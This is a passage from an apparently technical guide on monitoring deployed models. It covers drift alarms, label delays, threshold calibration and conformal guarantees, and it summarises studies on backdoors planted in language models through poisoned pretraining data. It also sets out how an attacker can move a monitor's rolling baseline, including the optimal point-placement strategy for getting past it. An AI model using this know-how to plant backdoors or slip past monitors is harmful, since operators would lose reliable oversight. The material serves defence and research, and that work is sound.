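Ordinary variety in traffic can also cause false alarms. Leong calibrated the monitor for DeBERTa on prompts from one source, then ran it on a harmless mixture that included general conversations, computer code and creative writing. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent, then fell to 2.6 per cent after Leong recalibrated the monitor on the mixture. Leong tested only one classifier in this way, but the email service could have the same problem. If it collected its baseline on a quiet Sunday, normal traffic could look like drift every Monday.

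### Error rates and late labels

To find out whether a change does harm, an operator can compare the model's answers with correct ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe a method that Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced in 2022:

1. Before launch, measure the model's error rate on labelled examples and add a margin for chance. This gives an upper limit on the normal error rate.
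2. After launch, calculate the average error rate since launch and subtract a margin. This gives a lower limit on the current average.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.

The two margins keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, whatever kind of shift occurs. With n labelled examples, the first margin can be √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where δ is the accepted chance that the true error rate lies above the limit.

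Suppose the spam filter makes errors on 2 per cent of 10,000 labelled messages. With δ at 2.5 per cent, the margin is 1.4 percentage points and the upper limit is 3.4 per cent. With a tolerance of one point, the lower limit has to exceed 4.4 per cent. If the true error rate is 6 per cent from launch, the same formula gives about 6,800 labelled messages before the second margin is small enough. The email service's reviewers could label that many in two weeks if they did nothing else. Sharper formulas need fewer labels, but the second margin also has to allow for repeated checks, which raises the number again.

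Averaging the error rate since launch can add more delay. If the rate has been 2 per cent for 90 days and then jumps to 6 per cent, the average takes another 30 days to reach 3 per cent, even with perfect measurements. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a violation by the expected error rate at a given moment, so earlier low error rates do not offset a later rise.

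Their method assumes that the correct answer arrives after each decision and before the next one. In many services it takes much longer. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, give the examples of medical diagnosis and credit scoring, where a prediction concerns something that has yet to happen. The delay is roughly:

time for a label to arrive + labels needed / labels received per day

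If the spam labels came from customers' reports and took three days to arrive, the two weeks above would become 17 days. If it takes a year to establish whether a borrower has defaulted, hiring more reviewers won't shorten the wait. The earliest labels can also be misleading, because customers may quickly report spam in their inbox but take weeks to notice a genuine message in the spam folder.

### Estimating harm without labels

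An operator who can't wait may try to estimate the error rate from unlabelled data. *Suitability Filter* (2025), a paper on evaluating classifiers after deployment, refers to this as unsupervised accuracy estimation. Amoukou and colleagues take a related approach, in which a second model predicts where the first is likely to be wrong:

1. Train the second model on labelled examples to estimate the size of the first model's error from the input alone.
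2. Choose a cut-off that separates cases with high errors from the rest as well as possible, while limiting how many cases above it really have low errors.
3. After launch, track the share of inputs above the cut-off and raise an alarm if it rises too far.

The second model does not have to be very accurate, because it only needs to rank high-error cases above low-error ones. Amoukou and colleagues tested this on four datasets, including house prices and demand for shared bicycles. They trained models without part of the data, then gradually added it back to simulate drift. The second models explained less than 30 per cent of the variation in errors, but the inputs above the cut-off still included 40 to 90 per cent of the high-error cases. After the drift, usually less than a quarter of the inputs above the cut-off had been wrongly flagged, although the figure sometimes reached 40 per cent.

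The method's guarantee against false alarms assumes that inputs that wrongly fall above the cut-off don't become more common. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic tests. The assumption could fail at the email service if customers began to receive a new kind of message that looked difficult but was easy to classify. Even when the assumption holds, the second model receives only inputs, so its estimates stay the same when customers tire of the newsletter and the real error rate rises.

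Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise that uses a few correct labels and many synthetic ones from another model. Suppose a language model labels 10,000 recent messages, and the spam filter disagrees with 4 per cent of those labels. People then label another 200 messages, and so does the language model. The filter disagrees with 12 of the people's labels (6 per cent) but only 10 of the language model's (5 per cent). The synthetic labels therefore seem to understate the error rate by one percentage point, and adding that to the original 4 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 5 per cent.

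This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the synthetic labels are poor, provided that the people label a random sample. If people and the language model rarely disagree, the correction varies little from one sample to the next, so the estimate is more precise and the monitor can use narrower margins. Zhang and colleagues report faster and more accurate monitoring than with existing methods in tests on images, language models and telecommunications. But the correction still needs some true labels from each period, so the method reduces the number of labels an operator has to collect but doesn't make them arrive sooner.

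Where people can judge cases straight away, they can also check whether an alarm matters. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish new data from old, then compared the model's answers with the correct ones on the examples the classifier most confidently identified as new. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the sample. For a window of 10,000 emails, that would be 10 to 100 labels, well within a day's work for the reviewers.

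### Choosing a window, a statistic and a baseline

The smallest change worth an alarm determines the window size. To detect a change that affects 5 per cent of the email service's requests, a window and baseline of 1,500 requests each would give a critical value of almost exactly 0.05, which allows no overlap between the shifted requests and normal ones. With 5,000 in each, the critical value is 0.027, and the window fills in about seven minutes. These critical values are for a single comparison. Checking every successive block of 5,000 would mean 200 comparisons a day and about ten false alarms at the 5 per cent level, so a continuous monitor needs a stricter threshold.

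Dividing traffic into groups makes it easier to detect changes concentrated in one group. If all 100 daily attacks came from one company that sends 1,000 requests a day, they would make up 10 per cent of its traffic instead of 0.01 per cent of the total. But a window of 1,000 requests from that company would take a day to fill, and thousands of separate monitors would produce more false alarms in total.

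KS tests on a few familiar numbers are a sensible start. They take little compute, and an alarm about prompt length or language gives the investigator somewhere to look. An operator worried about changes in meaning that these tests would miss could also use MMD on activations. Neither method can detect a pure concept shift, so the service should also label a random sample. If the reviewers set aside 50 of their 500 daily reviews for this, they would have 1,500 labels after a month, enough to estimate an error rate of 2 per cent to within about 0.7 percentage points.

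The baseline should usually be larger than the window, since this reduces noise without adding delay. With a window of 100, increasing the baseline from 100 to 10,000 lowers the critical value from 0.19 to 0.14. Leong tested streams in which the shifted share rose gradually to 30 per cent. The KS monitor detected the shift in 4 of 10 streams with 100 baseline scores and in all 10 with 500.

The baseline should also include normal variation in the service's traffic, such as weekends, the end of the month and every major language. For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling baseline, which the operator updates with recent data. This reduces alarms about seasonal changes, but a slow decline can become part of the baseline before the monitor detects it. Monthly comparisons with an older, fixed baseline help prevent this. An attacker can also exploit the updates by feeding in data that gradually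 make an attack look normal, so the operator has to check new data before adding them.

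## Check training data and the monitor's baseline for poisoning

The detection latency of poisoning is the time from planting the poisoned data to training on them, plus the time from training to the first visible effect.

Suppose the attacker in the spam-filter example planted the 300 false labels on a Tuesday, the filter was retrained that Sunday, and the attacker then waited three weeks before sending spam that contained the product name. If a customer complained two hours after the first message, the operator might record a latency of two hours. The latency since planting would be 26 days, five before retraining and 21 after it.

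The filter had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, in this case the product name. A backdoor may not change accuracy on inputs without the trigger, so a monitor that tracks error rates could have missed it for all 21 days.

An attacker has less control over whether poisoned text gets into the training data when a language model is trained on web pages, because the page has to be collected and then survive filtering. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting text in public comments to estimate the odds. Of 181,857 web pages, 3.4 per cent had comments. Text extraction kept 72 per cent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 per cent of the pages with those comments passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13 per cent, so planted text would get through on about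 one page in 750.

A backdoor planted during pretraining, the initial stage of training, may barely show until the model is trained further. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to fine-tune them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was barely visible after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation, but it emerged after the clean fine-tuning. In the most effective version of the attack, the largest model was given 32 attempts at each prompt containing the trigger, and it issued the attacker's command at least once on 92 per cent of those prompts.

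### Where the data came from

The easiest check is to record where each training example came from, when it arrived and which account supplied it. At the email service, this record would reveal the cluster of false labels before Sunday.

For data from the web, the record should include a hash, a short code computed from the content, because a page can change after someone lists it in a dataset and before a developer downloads it. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), attackers could exploit this gap to poison 0.01 per cent (roughly 40,000) of the captioned images in LAION-400M for about $60.

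Provenance checks miss poison that arrives through a reputable source. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, the poisoned comments were on pages the attacker did not own, so a list of trusted websites would not have excluded them. Ordinary quality filters cannot be relied on to catch the poison either. They removed most of the poisoned pages, but they also removed a similar share of pages with natural comments (7.2 per cent passed), so they were not responding to the poison.

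### Outliers among the activations

Poisoned examples that teach a model the same trick often produce similar activations, which can set them apart from other examples with the same label. The spectral signatures method, which the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Tran and colleagues in 2018, searches for an anomalous direction in these activations:

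1. Train the model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take the examples with one label, such as "safe", and record their activations in a late layer.
3. Subtract the average from each list of activations.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Score each example by the square of its component in that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, repeat for the other labels, and retrain.

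The method works best when the poison accounts for much of the variation. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and their average lies a distance Δ from the clean average, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in that direction. Suppose customers marked 20,000 messages as safe that week, of which the 300 poisoned ones make up 1.5 per cent. To add as much variance as the main ordinary difference between messages, perhaps that between newsletters and personal letters, the poisoned messages' average would have to lie about eight standard deviations from the clean average. If only 0.01 per cent were poisoned, the distance would have to be 100 standard deviations.

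Activation clustering divides the examples into groups instead:

1. Record the activations for one label, as above.
2. Compress each list to a few numbers, for instance ten, because distances are less informative in hundreds of dimensions.
3. Choose two centres, assign each example to the nearer one, move each centre to the average of its examples, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
4. Look for a group that is much smaller and tighter than the other.
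5. Read a sample from it, or train a model without it and see how that model classifies its members. If the new filter calls the 300 messages spam, their labels are suspect.
6. Remove or relabel the poisoned examples and retrain.

This can also fail when the poison is rare, because the two groups may be newsletters and letters, with the poison in one of them. Both methods compare examples that share a label, but most web text has no labels. An attacker can also choose poison that resembles clean data. In a test of one such attack, *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) found that the distances for clean and poisoned examples largely overlapped, so no threshold could separate them well.

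Newer filters may do better. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports an average detection rate of 98.4 per cent on 19 poisoned datasets, compared with 47, 37 and 7 per cent for three other methods. These figures come from the filter's developers. The filter also removed 5.4 per cent of the clean examples. Training can usually do without those examples, but there are too many to review by hand.

### The model before and after retraining

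Before releasing a retrained filter, the operator should run the old and new versions on a fixed test set that outsiders cannot add to. The operator should compare error rates and also read the messages on which the versions disagree, because the error rate stays the same if retraining corrects 40 mistakes and introduces 40 others.

The test misses a backdoor if the set does not contain the trigger. If one message in 100,000 mentions the product name, a set of 10,000 messages has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. Even a test with the right trigger could have missed the backdoor at that stage, so the operator has to repeat the comparison after each round of training.

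The new training messages make a useful second test set, because the poisoned ones contain the trigger. If 300 messages contain the same product name, and the old filter marks them as spam but the new one marks them as safe, someone should find out who labelled them. This check fails if the attacker chose messages that the old filter also marked as safe. Methods such as Neural Cleanse are designed to reconstruct possible triggers from the finished model.

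### Live behaviour

The remaining check is to monitor the model while it is in use. An action monitor can flag an agent's attempt to download and run an unknown program, whatever text prompted it. Another method, STRIP, heavily alters an input and flags that input if the model's prediction hardly changes, because a trigger can outweigh everything else in the input.

Neither can detect a backdoor before the trigger arrives. When Hu and colleagues removed the trigger from their test prompts, the poisoned models issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. However, the trigger could arrive soon. Their most effective one was the kind of ordinary text a user's own request might contain, so the attacker would not have to send anything.

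Live monitoring can also miss harmful answers that look normal. Graf and colleagues planted text that made models favour one of two competing companies. A single recommendation of the favoured company would not look suspicious, so an operator would need to compare many answers to find the bias.

### A near-constant number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, examines how much poison these checks need to find. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount for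 their size.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and trained three models for each combination of settings, 72 in total. The backdoor caused a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured its effect by the rise in perplexity, roughly how unpredictable the text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

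The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and perplexity rose by more than 200, but it failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples in fine-tuning from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

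A threshold on the share of suspicious data is therefore misleading. If a developer investigated whenever suspicious text exceeded 0.001 per cent of the total, the 250 documents would raise an alarm for the smallest model but not for the largest, although the attack worked equally well on both. Similarly, 300 poisoned labels make up 1.5 per cent of 20,000 labels but only 0.15 per cent of 200,000. The email service should instead count similar labels from related accounts and investigate any large group, however much other data the service has.

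The number of documents that should prompt an investigation is uncertain. Poisoning with 100 documents failed in this test, but Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack that worked with 100 fine-tuning examples. Large datasets also contain many harmless groups of near-identical documents, such as standard contracts, so a count-based threshold produces more false flags as the data grow.

If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents to get past a filter, and the attacker can't tell which ones will, the attacker has to plant 250 / (1 − detection rate) documents. That is about 470 at a detection rate of 47 per cent and 15,600 at 98.4 per cent.

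*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes two limits of the study by Souly and colleagues. Producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and the largest model was far smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

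Hu and colleagues filled some of these gaps in 2026. They showed that a backdoor for harmful actions could survive clean fine-tuning, and its final success rate rose from 13 per cent in their smallest model to 93 per cent in their largest. The trigger still sometimes worked in the largest model when poison made up 0.0005 per cent of the training text, or about 500,000 tokens. That is close to Souly and colleagues' 420,000. But Hu and colleagues trained all three model sizes on the same amount of text, so comparing them does not separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from the effect of their share of the text.

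Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for their planted preferences. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. The effect of scale may depend on the type of poison. Some researchers still measure poison as a fraction of the training data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) cites a 2026 model of how data quality affects training, and that model uses the poisoned fraction. The fraction may be suitable for predicting general damage, but Souly and colleagues' results make it a poor basis for ruling out a backdoor.

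### How an attacker moves a mean

A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can also be poisoned. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed one of the simplest designs, in which the monitor stores the mean of past data points and flags any new point more than a fixed radius from it. Points that are not flagged then update the mean.

An attacker who wants the monitor to accept a distant point can move the mean towards it. The best strategy is to place each new point one radius from the current mean, in the direction of the target. Suppose the radius is 1, the monitor starts with 1,000 points, and the attacker needs to move the mean by 5.

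If the monitor keeps all its data, each new point has less influence than the one before. The first attack point moves the mean by about 1/1,001, the next by 1/1,002, and so on. After i attack points, the total is:

1/1,001 + 1/1,002 + … + 1/(1,000 + i) ≈ ln(1 + i/1,000)

Setting this equal to 5 gives i = 1,000 × (e⁵ − 1), or about 147,000 points.

A mean of fixed size gives each new point a weight of 1/1,000, however many have come before:

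new mean = old mean + (new point − old mean) / 1,000

Each attack point now moves the mean by 0.001, so 5,000 are enough. Keeping all the data is safer only because the mean responds more and more slowly to new points, including those that reflect a real change in customers' habits.

Both results match Kloft and Laskov's theorems, which assume that the attacker always knows the current mean and supplies every new data point. In the email service, however, nearly all requests come from customers.

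### How harmless traffic limits the shift

Suppose a share ν of new points comes from the attacker and the harmless ones are still centred on the original mean. Once the fixed-size mean has moved by D, an attack point pushes it 1/1,000 further, while a harmless point pulls it back by D/1,000 on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift can never exceed:

D = ν / (1 − ν)

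| Shift, in radii | Attack points if the monitor keeps all data | Attack points for a fixed-size mean | Share of traffic needed for a fixed-size mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 5 | 147,000 | 5,000 | 83% |

The figures in the two middle columns apply when all new points come from the attacker, while the last column also accounts for harmless traffic. At the email service, the 100 daily attacks could together move the mean by only 0.0001 radii.

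The formula assumes that the monitor continues to learn from every harmless point. In practice, the monitor would start to reject some of these points as the mean moved away, so they would pull the mean back less. Once the mean had moved more than two radii, the monitor would flag all the original harmless traffic, and the operator would almost certainly notice. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that restores a safe version of the mean and pauses learning if the false-positive rate exceeds a limit. With this rule, the maximum shift is only slightly larger than in the simple formula. For an attacker with 15 per cent of traffic and a false-positive limit of 0.5 per cent, it is 0.182 instead of 0.176.

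Small shifts can be enough to let a real attack through. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 types of web attack against a monitor trained on 1,000 ordinary web requests. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the threshold, so an attacker would have needed to control between 5.5 and 15 per cent of the traffic. For one attack, the formula gave 15.2 per cent, and in simulation that attack failed with 14 per cent of the traffic and succeeded with 16 per cent.

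Separate baselines are therefore easier to poison. In the earlier example of a company whose traffic is 10 per cent attacks, the attacker could move the company's mean by 0.11 radii, which would have been enough for 5 of the 20 attacks in Kloft and Laskov's test. An operator that uses separate baselines needs stricter rules for updating them.

### Detectors that resisted poisoning

A more complex monitor may be harder to poison. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the input is abnormal. The data came from a small water-treatment plant built for research, where an attacker could, for example, report a false water level to make a tank overflow. The autoencoders were retrained regularly on new readings that had not raised an alarm.

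Poisoning could not hide any of ten attacks at full size. When Kravchik and Shabtai made the false readings smaller, it could hide four. Adding two related sensors to the monitor stopped three of these, and halving the detection threshold stopped the fourth. Sensors outside the attacker's control limited how far the monitor's baseline could move, as harmless traffic did in the earlier example. A false water level, for instance, is harder to hide when the monitor also measures the flow into the tank.

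A follow-up by the same researchers and a third colleague was less reassuring. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) simulated seven of the attacks in a different set-up, and poisoning succeeded for most of them. However, the attacker was assumed to have full knowledge of the detector, and often needed more poisoned data than there were training data. A lower threshold again helped protect against poisoning, as did examining longer sequences of readings. In a test on artificial data, poisoning one detector took 8 samples and another 5, but getting past both at once took 62.

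Autoencoders can therefore be poisoned, and the results for one plant may not apply to email. The two studies do support using several related measurements and running two different monitors side by side.

### When to freeze, delay or approve an update

A frozen baseline can't be poisoned after its creation, though it doesn't stop an attacker who stays within it. It suits stable data and small groups in which one sender could supply 5 per cent or more of the points. Elsewhere, drift would gradually cause too many false alarms, so the operator should freeze the baseline only while investigating an attack or an unexplained rise in false positives. Kloft and Laskov found 0.5 per cent a reasonable limit on the false-positive rate for their web data. The email service can review only 500 alerts a day, so its limit would have to be about 0.05 per cent.

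For ordinary updates, a delay is usually better. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-positive rate reliably. But the delay must also give people time to find attacks. In the email incident described earlier, a reviewer recognised the attack after more than 49 hours, so a one-day delay would have let some of the attacker's data into the baseline. A one-week delay would have kept that data out, but the baseline would always be a week old.

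An update should require a person's approval if it moves the baseline unusually far or if a few accounts supply much of the new data. The new baseline must be compared with a frozen copy as well as with last week's version. If the limit were 0.05 radii a week, an attacker could move the mean by 0.02 radii every week without exceeding it. After ten weeks, the mean would have moved 0.2 radii, more than any of Kloft and Laskov's 20 attacks required.

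The operator can also cap each account's contribution. An account that supplies at most 1 per cent of the data can move a fixed-size mean by only about 0.01 radii. But 50 such accounts could together supply half the data and move the mean by a full radius, so the cap should apply to groups of related accounts.

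## Set the threshold for single inputs

The operator can set a threshold for single requests without examples of attacks, because the false-positive rate depends only on how harmless requests score. The operator then tests the threshold on attacks to measure how many it catches.

1. Choose a target false-positive rate, α.
2. Collect harmless requests that resemble live traffic as closely as possible. These form the calibration set.
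3. Score them with the finished monitor and sort the scores.
4. Take the (1 − α) quantile, which is the score that only a share α of the calibration set exceeds. If α is 1 per cent and the set contains 10,000 requests, 100 of them score higher.
5. Apply this threshold to a separate collection of harmless requests and check what share the monitor flags.
6. Run known attacks through the monitor and report the detection rate for each kind.

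Live traffic, the obvious source for step 2, contains attacks. At the email service, one request in 10,000 is an attack on average. This hardly affects the threshold if α is 1 per cent. If α is 0.01 per cent, however, only one of 10,000 scores may exceed the threshold, and if that score belongs to an attack, the threshold could be too high. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring requests in the calibration set and remove any attacks.

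Some monitors score a response several times while the model is still writing it, which gives a safe response several chances to cross the threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) counts a false alarm if a safe response crosses the threshold at any step. Operators of such monitors should calibrate the threshold on the most suspicious score in each response.

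### What 500 reviews a day allow

The choice of α determines how many flags reach the reviewers and how many of those are attacks. If b is the base rate and d the detection rate:

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × α)

The detection rates below are invented. They describe a slightly weaker monitor than the one in the first section, which caught 60 per cent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.04 per cent. The last column assumes that reviewers pick flags at random when there are more than 500.

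| False-positive rate | Detection rate | False flags a day | Attacks flagged | Precision | Attacks reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% | 4 or 5 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 1,000 | 60 | 5.7% | 28 |
| 0.045% | 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% | 50 |
| 0.01% | 30% | 100 | 30 | 23% | 30 |

The third row comes from setting the total number of flags equal to the reviewers' capacity:

999,900 × α + 100 × d = 500

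With d at 50 per cent, α is 0.045 per cent, or about 1 harmless request in 2,200. It would be 0.05 per cent if the monitor caught nothing and 0.04 per cent if it caught everything, so the operator can estimate the acceptable false-positive rate before knowing how good the monitor is.

This is Axelsson's base-rate argument applied to a staffing limit. Axelsson considered a ceiling of 100 false alarms a day in the 2000 journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His imaginary installation, with 100,000 events and two attacks a day, would reach that ceiling at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Only about 2 per cent of its alarms would then be real.

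Axelsson also cited research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm long before half of its warnings are false. By that standard, a precision of 10 per cent is far too low. But he knew of no such experiments in computer security, and people whose whole job is to review alerts may tolerate more false ones than operators who have other work to do. The email service could test this by slipping known attacks into the queue and counting how many the reviewers miss.

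### Minimising expected cost

The limit of 500 reflects how many reviewers the service employs, which may be too few or too many. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the two extremes. Acting on every alert is expensive when most are false, while ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. An operator who can change the number of reviewers could look for the cheapest point in between:

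daily cost = false flags × cost of a false flag + missed attacks × cost of a missed attack

Suppose a false flag costs $5 of a reviewer's time and a missed attack costs M dollars. At the rates in the table, the daily cost is $50,000 + 10M at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, $5,000 + 40M at 0.1 per cent and $500 + 70M at 0.01 per cent. The 0.01 per cent threshold is cheapest if M is below $150, the 0.1 per cent threshold if M is between $150 and $1,500, and the 1 per cent threshold if M is above $1,500.

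M is hard to estimate when a few attacks do most of the damage. Suppose a missed attack usually costs $50, but occasionally one leads to the theft of $1 million. If this happens once in 20,000 missed attacks, M is about $100 and the strictest threshold is best. If it happens once in 5,000, M is $250 and the middle threshold is best. If it happens once in 500, M is $2,050 and the loosest is best. With the middle threshold, the service misses about 14,600 attacks a year. Even a full year without a major theft would not rule out a rate of 1 in 5,000 at the usual 5 per cent level, so experience is a poor guide to which of the first two rates is right.

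Axelsson raised a related problem in 1999. He called the probabilities in his example subjective and noted that finding an optimal threshold requires knowing what the measurements look like both in normal operation and under attack. An operator can measure normal operation, but attackers can change what an attack looks like at any time.

The calculation is more robust if it starts with a proposed change and works back to the break-even value of preventing an attack. Moving from 0.045 to 0.1 per cent would add 550 false flags a day, at a cost of $2,750, and catch ten more attacks. Hiring the extra reviewers is therefore worthwhile if preventing an attack is worth more than $275. A manager may be able to judge whether it is without knowing M precisely.

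### The conformal quantile

The quantile in step 4 is only an estimate, since another sample of harmless requests would give a slightly different one. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach statistical guarantees to a model's outputs, makes a small correction for this. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set the threshold at the kth-lowest of the n calibration scores, where:

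k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 999 calibration examples and α at 1 per cent, k is 990, and the monitor flags any request whose score exceeds the 990th-lowest calibration score. The probability that it flags a new harmless request is then at most 1 per cent.

This guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the requests carries no information, so the new request could just as well have been one of the calibration examples. If there are no ties, the new request is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when the operator ranks all the scores together. The monitor flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000. Ties can only lower that probability.

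The guarantee holds regardless of how good the scores are. Even a monitor that assigned scores at random would satisfy it, but that monitor would flag only about 1 per cent of attacks.

A very low α requires a large calibration set. If α is 0.01 per cent and the set has 9,998 examples, the formula sets the threshold at the 9,999th-lowest score, which does not exist. The guarantee would then hold only if the monitor never flagged anything. With 9,999 examples, the threshold is the highest score in the set. If α is 0.045 per cent, the set needs at least 2,222 examples.

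These minimums are too small in practice. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, whereas an operator normally has only one. For a single set, the true false-positive rate follows a known distribution:

Beta(m, n + 1 − m), where m = (n + 1) × α, rounded down

With 9,999 examples and α at 0.01 per cent, m is 1, and the true rate has a 37 per cent chance of being above the target and a 14 per cent chance of being more than double it. With 99,999 examples, the chance that it is more than double falls to 0.5 per cent. The relative error is roughly 1/√(nα), so the email service would need about 220,000 harmless requests to get within about 10 per cent of a 0.045 per cent target. It receives that many in just over five hours but should sample them over several weeks,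 as with a drift baseline.

An operator who can't accept a 37 per cent chance of missing the target can ask for a stronger guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues distinguish thresholds that keep the error rate below a limit on average from those that do so with high probability. They suggest the second kind when a single violation would be serious and there are enough calibration examples. It takes about 30,000 examples to be 95 per cent sure that the true rate is at most 0.01 per cent, even if the threshold is set at their highest score.

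The formula behind a guarantee also matters. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) derives a limit on the false-positive rate from an inequality that covers every possible threshold at once:

false-positive rate ≤ α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With 30,000 examples and δ at 5 per cent, the second term is 0.78 percentage points, far too large for a target of 0.01 per cent. Reducing it to 0.01 percentage points would take 184 million examples, or six months of the email service's traffic. The same work notes that limiting false positives does not by itself limit the share of attacks a monitor misses.

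### ConformalGuard

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested conformal thresholds on 39,935 emails from public collections. They trained BERT, a small language model, to score how suspicious each email was. They also scored the emails with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, two general-purpose models since replaced by newer ones, using only a prompt that asked for the probability of phishing. For each model, they compared an ordinary threshold, chosen on a validation set, with a conformal one based on 2,000 legitimate emails. The target false-positive rate was 1 per cent.

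| Model | Distinct scores | False-positive rate, ordinary | Detection rate, ordinary | False-positive rate, conformal | Detection rate, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

All three conformal thresholds met the target, but the one for GPT-4o missed almost half of the unwanted emails. Claude and GPT-4o gave round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9, so large groups of emails had the same score, and a threshold can only include or exclude a whole group. Two standard ways of rescaling the scores changed nothing for these two models, because rescaling can't separate emails with equal scores.

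Finer scores made the conformal threshold work better. Bista and colleagues raised the number of distinct scores to 105 by averaging three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness in its answers. The threshold then caught 73.2 per cent of unwanted emails at a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent. Anyone who asks a language model for a suspicion score should count how many different values it gives before calibrating the score.

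Even at a target of 0.1 per cent, BERT caught 96.8 per cent of the unwanted emails, compared with 4 per cent for Claude. However, a simple classifier could identify which collection an email came from with 97.7 per cent accuracy, so BERT may have learned the differences between the collections as well as the signs of phishing. Also, 71 per cent of the unwanted emails were spam, which may be easier to recognise than a targeted attack.

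The email service also has a much lower base rate than the test. When Bista and colleagues simulated a mailbox in which 2 per cent of messages were unwanted, BERT's conformal threshold had a precision of 77.6 per cent. At the service's base rate of 0.01 per cent, the same error rates would give a precision of 1.6 per cent and about 6,000 false flags a day. A threshold of 0.045 per cent would need more calibration emails than the 2,000 in the study.

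### When live traffic differs from the calibration set

Exchangeability fails if the calibration set does not resemble live traffic. Bista and colleagues note that the limit on the false-positive rate then rises from α to α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between harmless calibration traffic and harmless live traffic, or the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two. A strict threshold is especially vulnerable because a small ε can be much larger than α. If a new customer starts sending the email service 1,000 automated invoices a day and all of them score above the threshold, false flags rise from 450 to 1,450 a day, even though the invoices make up only 0.1 per cent of traffic.

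The guarantee in ConformalGuard failed when the calibration emails came from one public collection and the legitimate test emails came from another. BERT's false-positive rate was then 2.1 per cent, twice the target. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found a larger failure in monitors that compare the text of AI agents' replies. A threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies flagged 15 of 192 new ones from one model and 69 of 192 from another. Raising the threshold to this level had also reduced the problems caught in the first model's replies from 11 of 19 to 1. The new replies involved different requests and different source formats, so it is unclear which change caused the false flags.

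The most detailed evidence comes from Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*. They tested four detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it would normally refuse:

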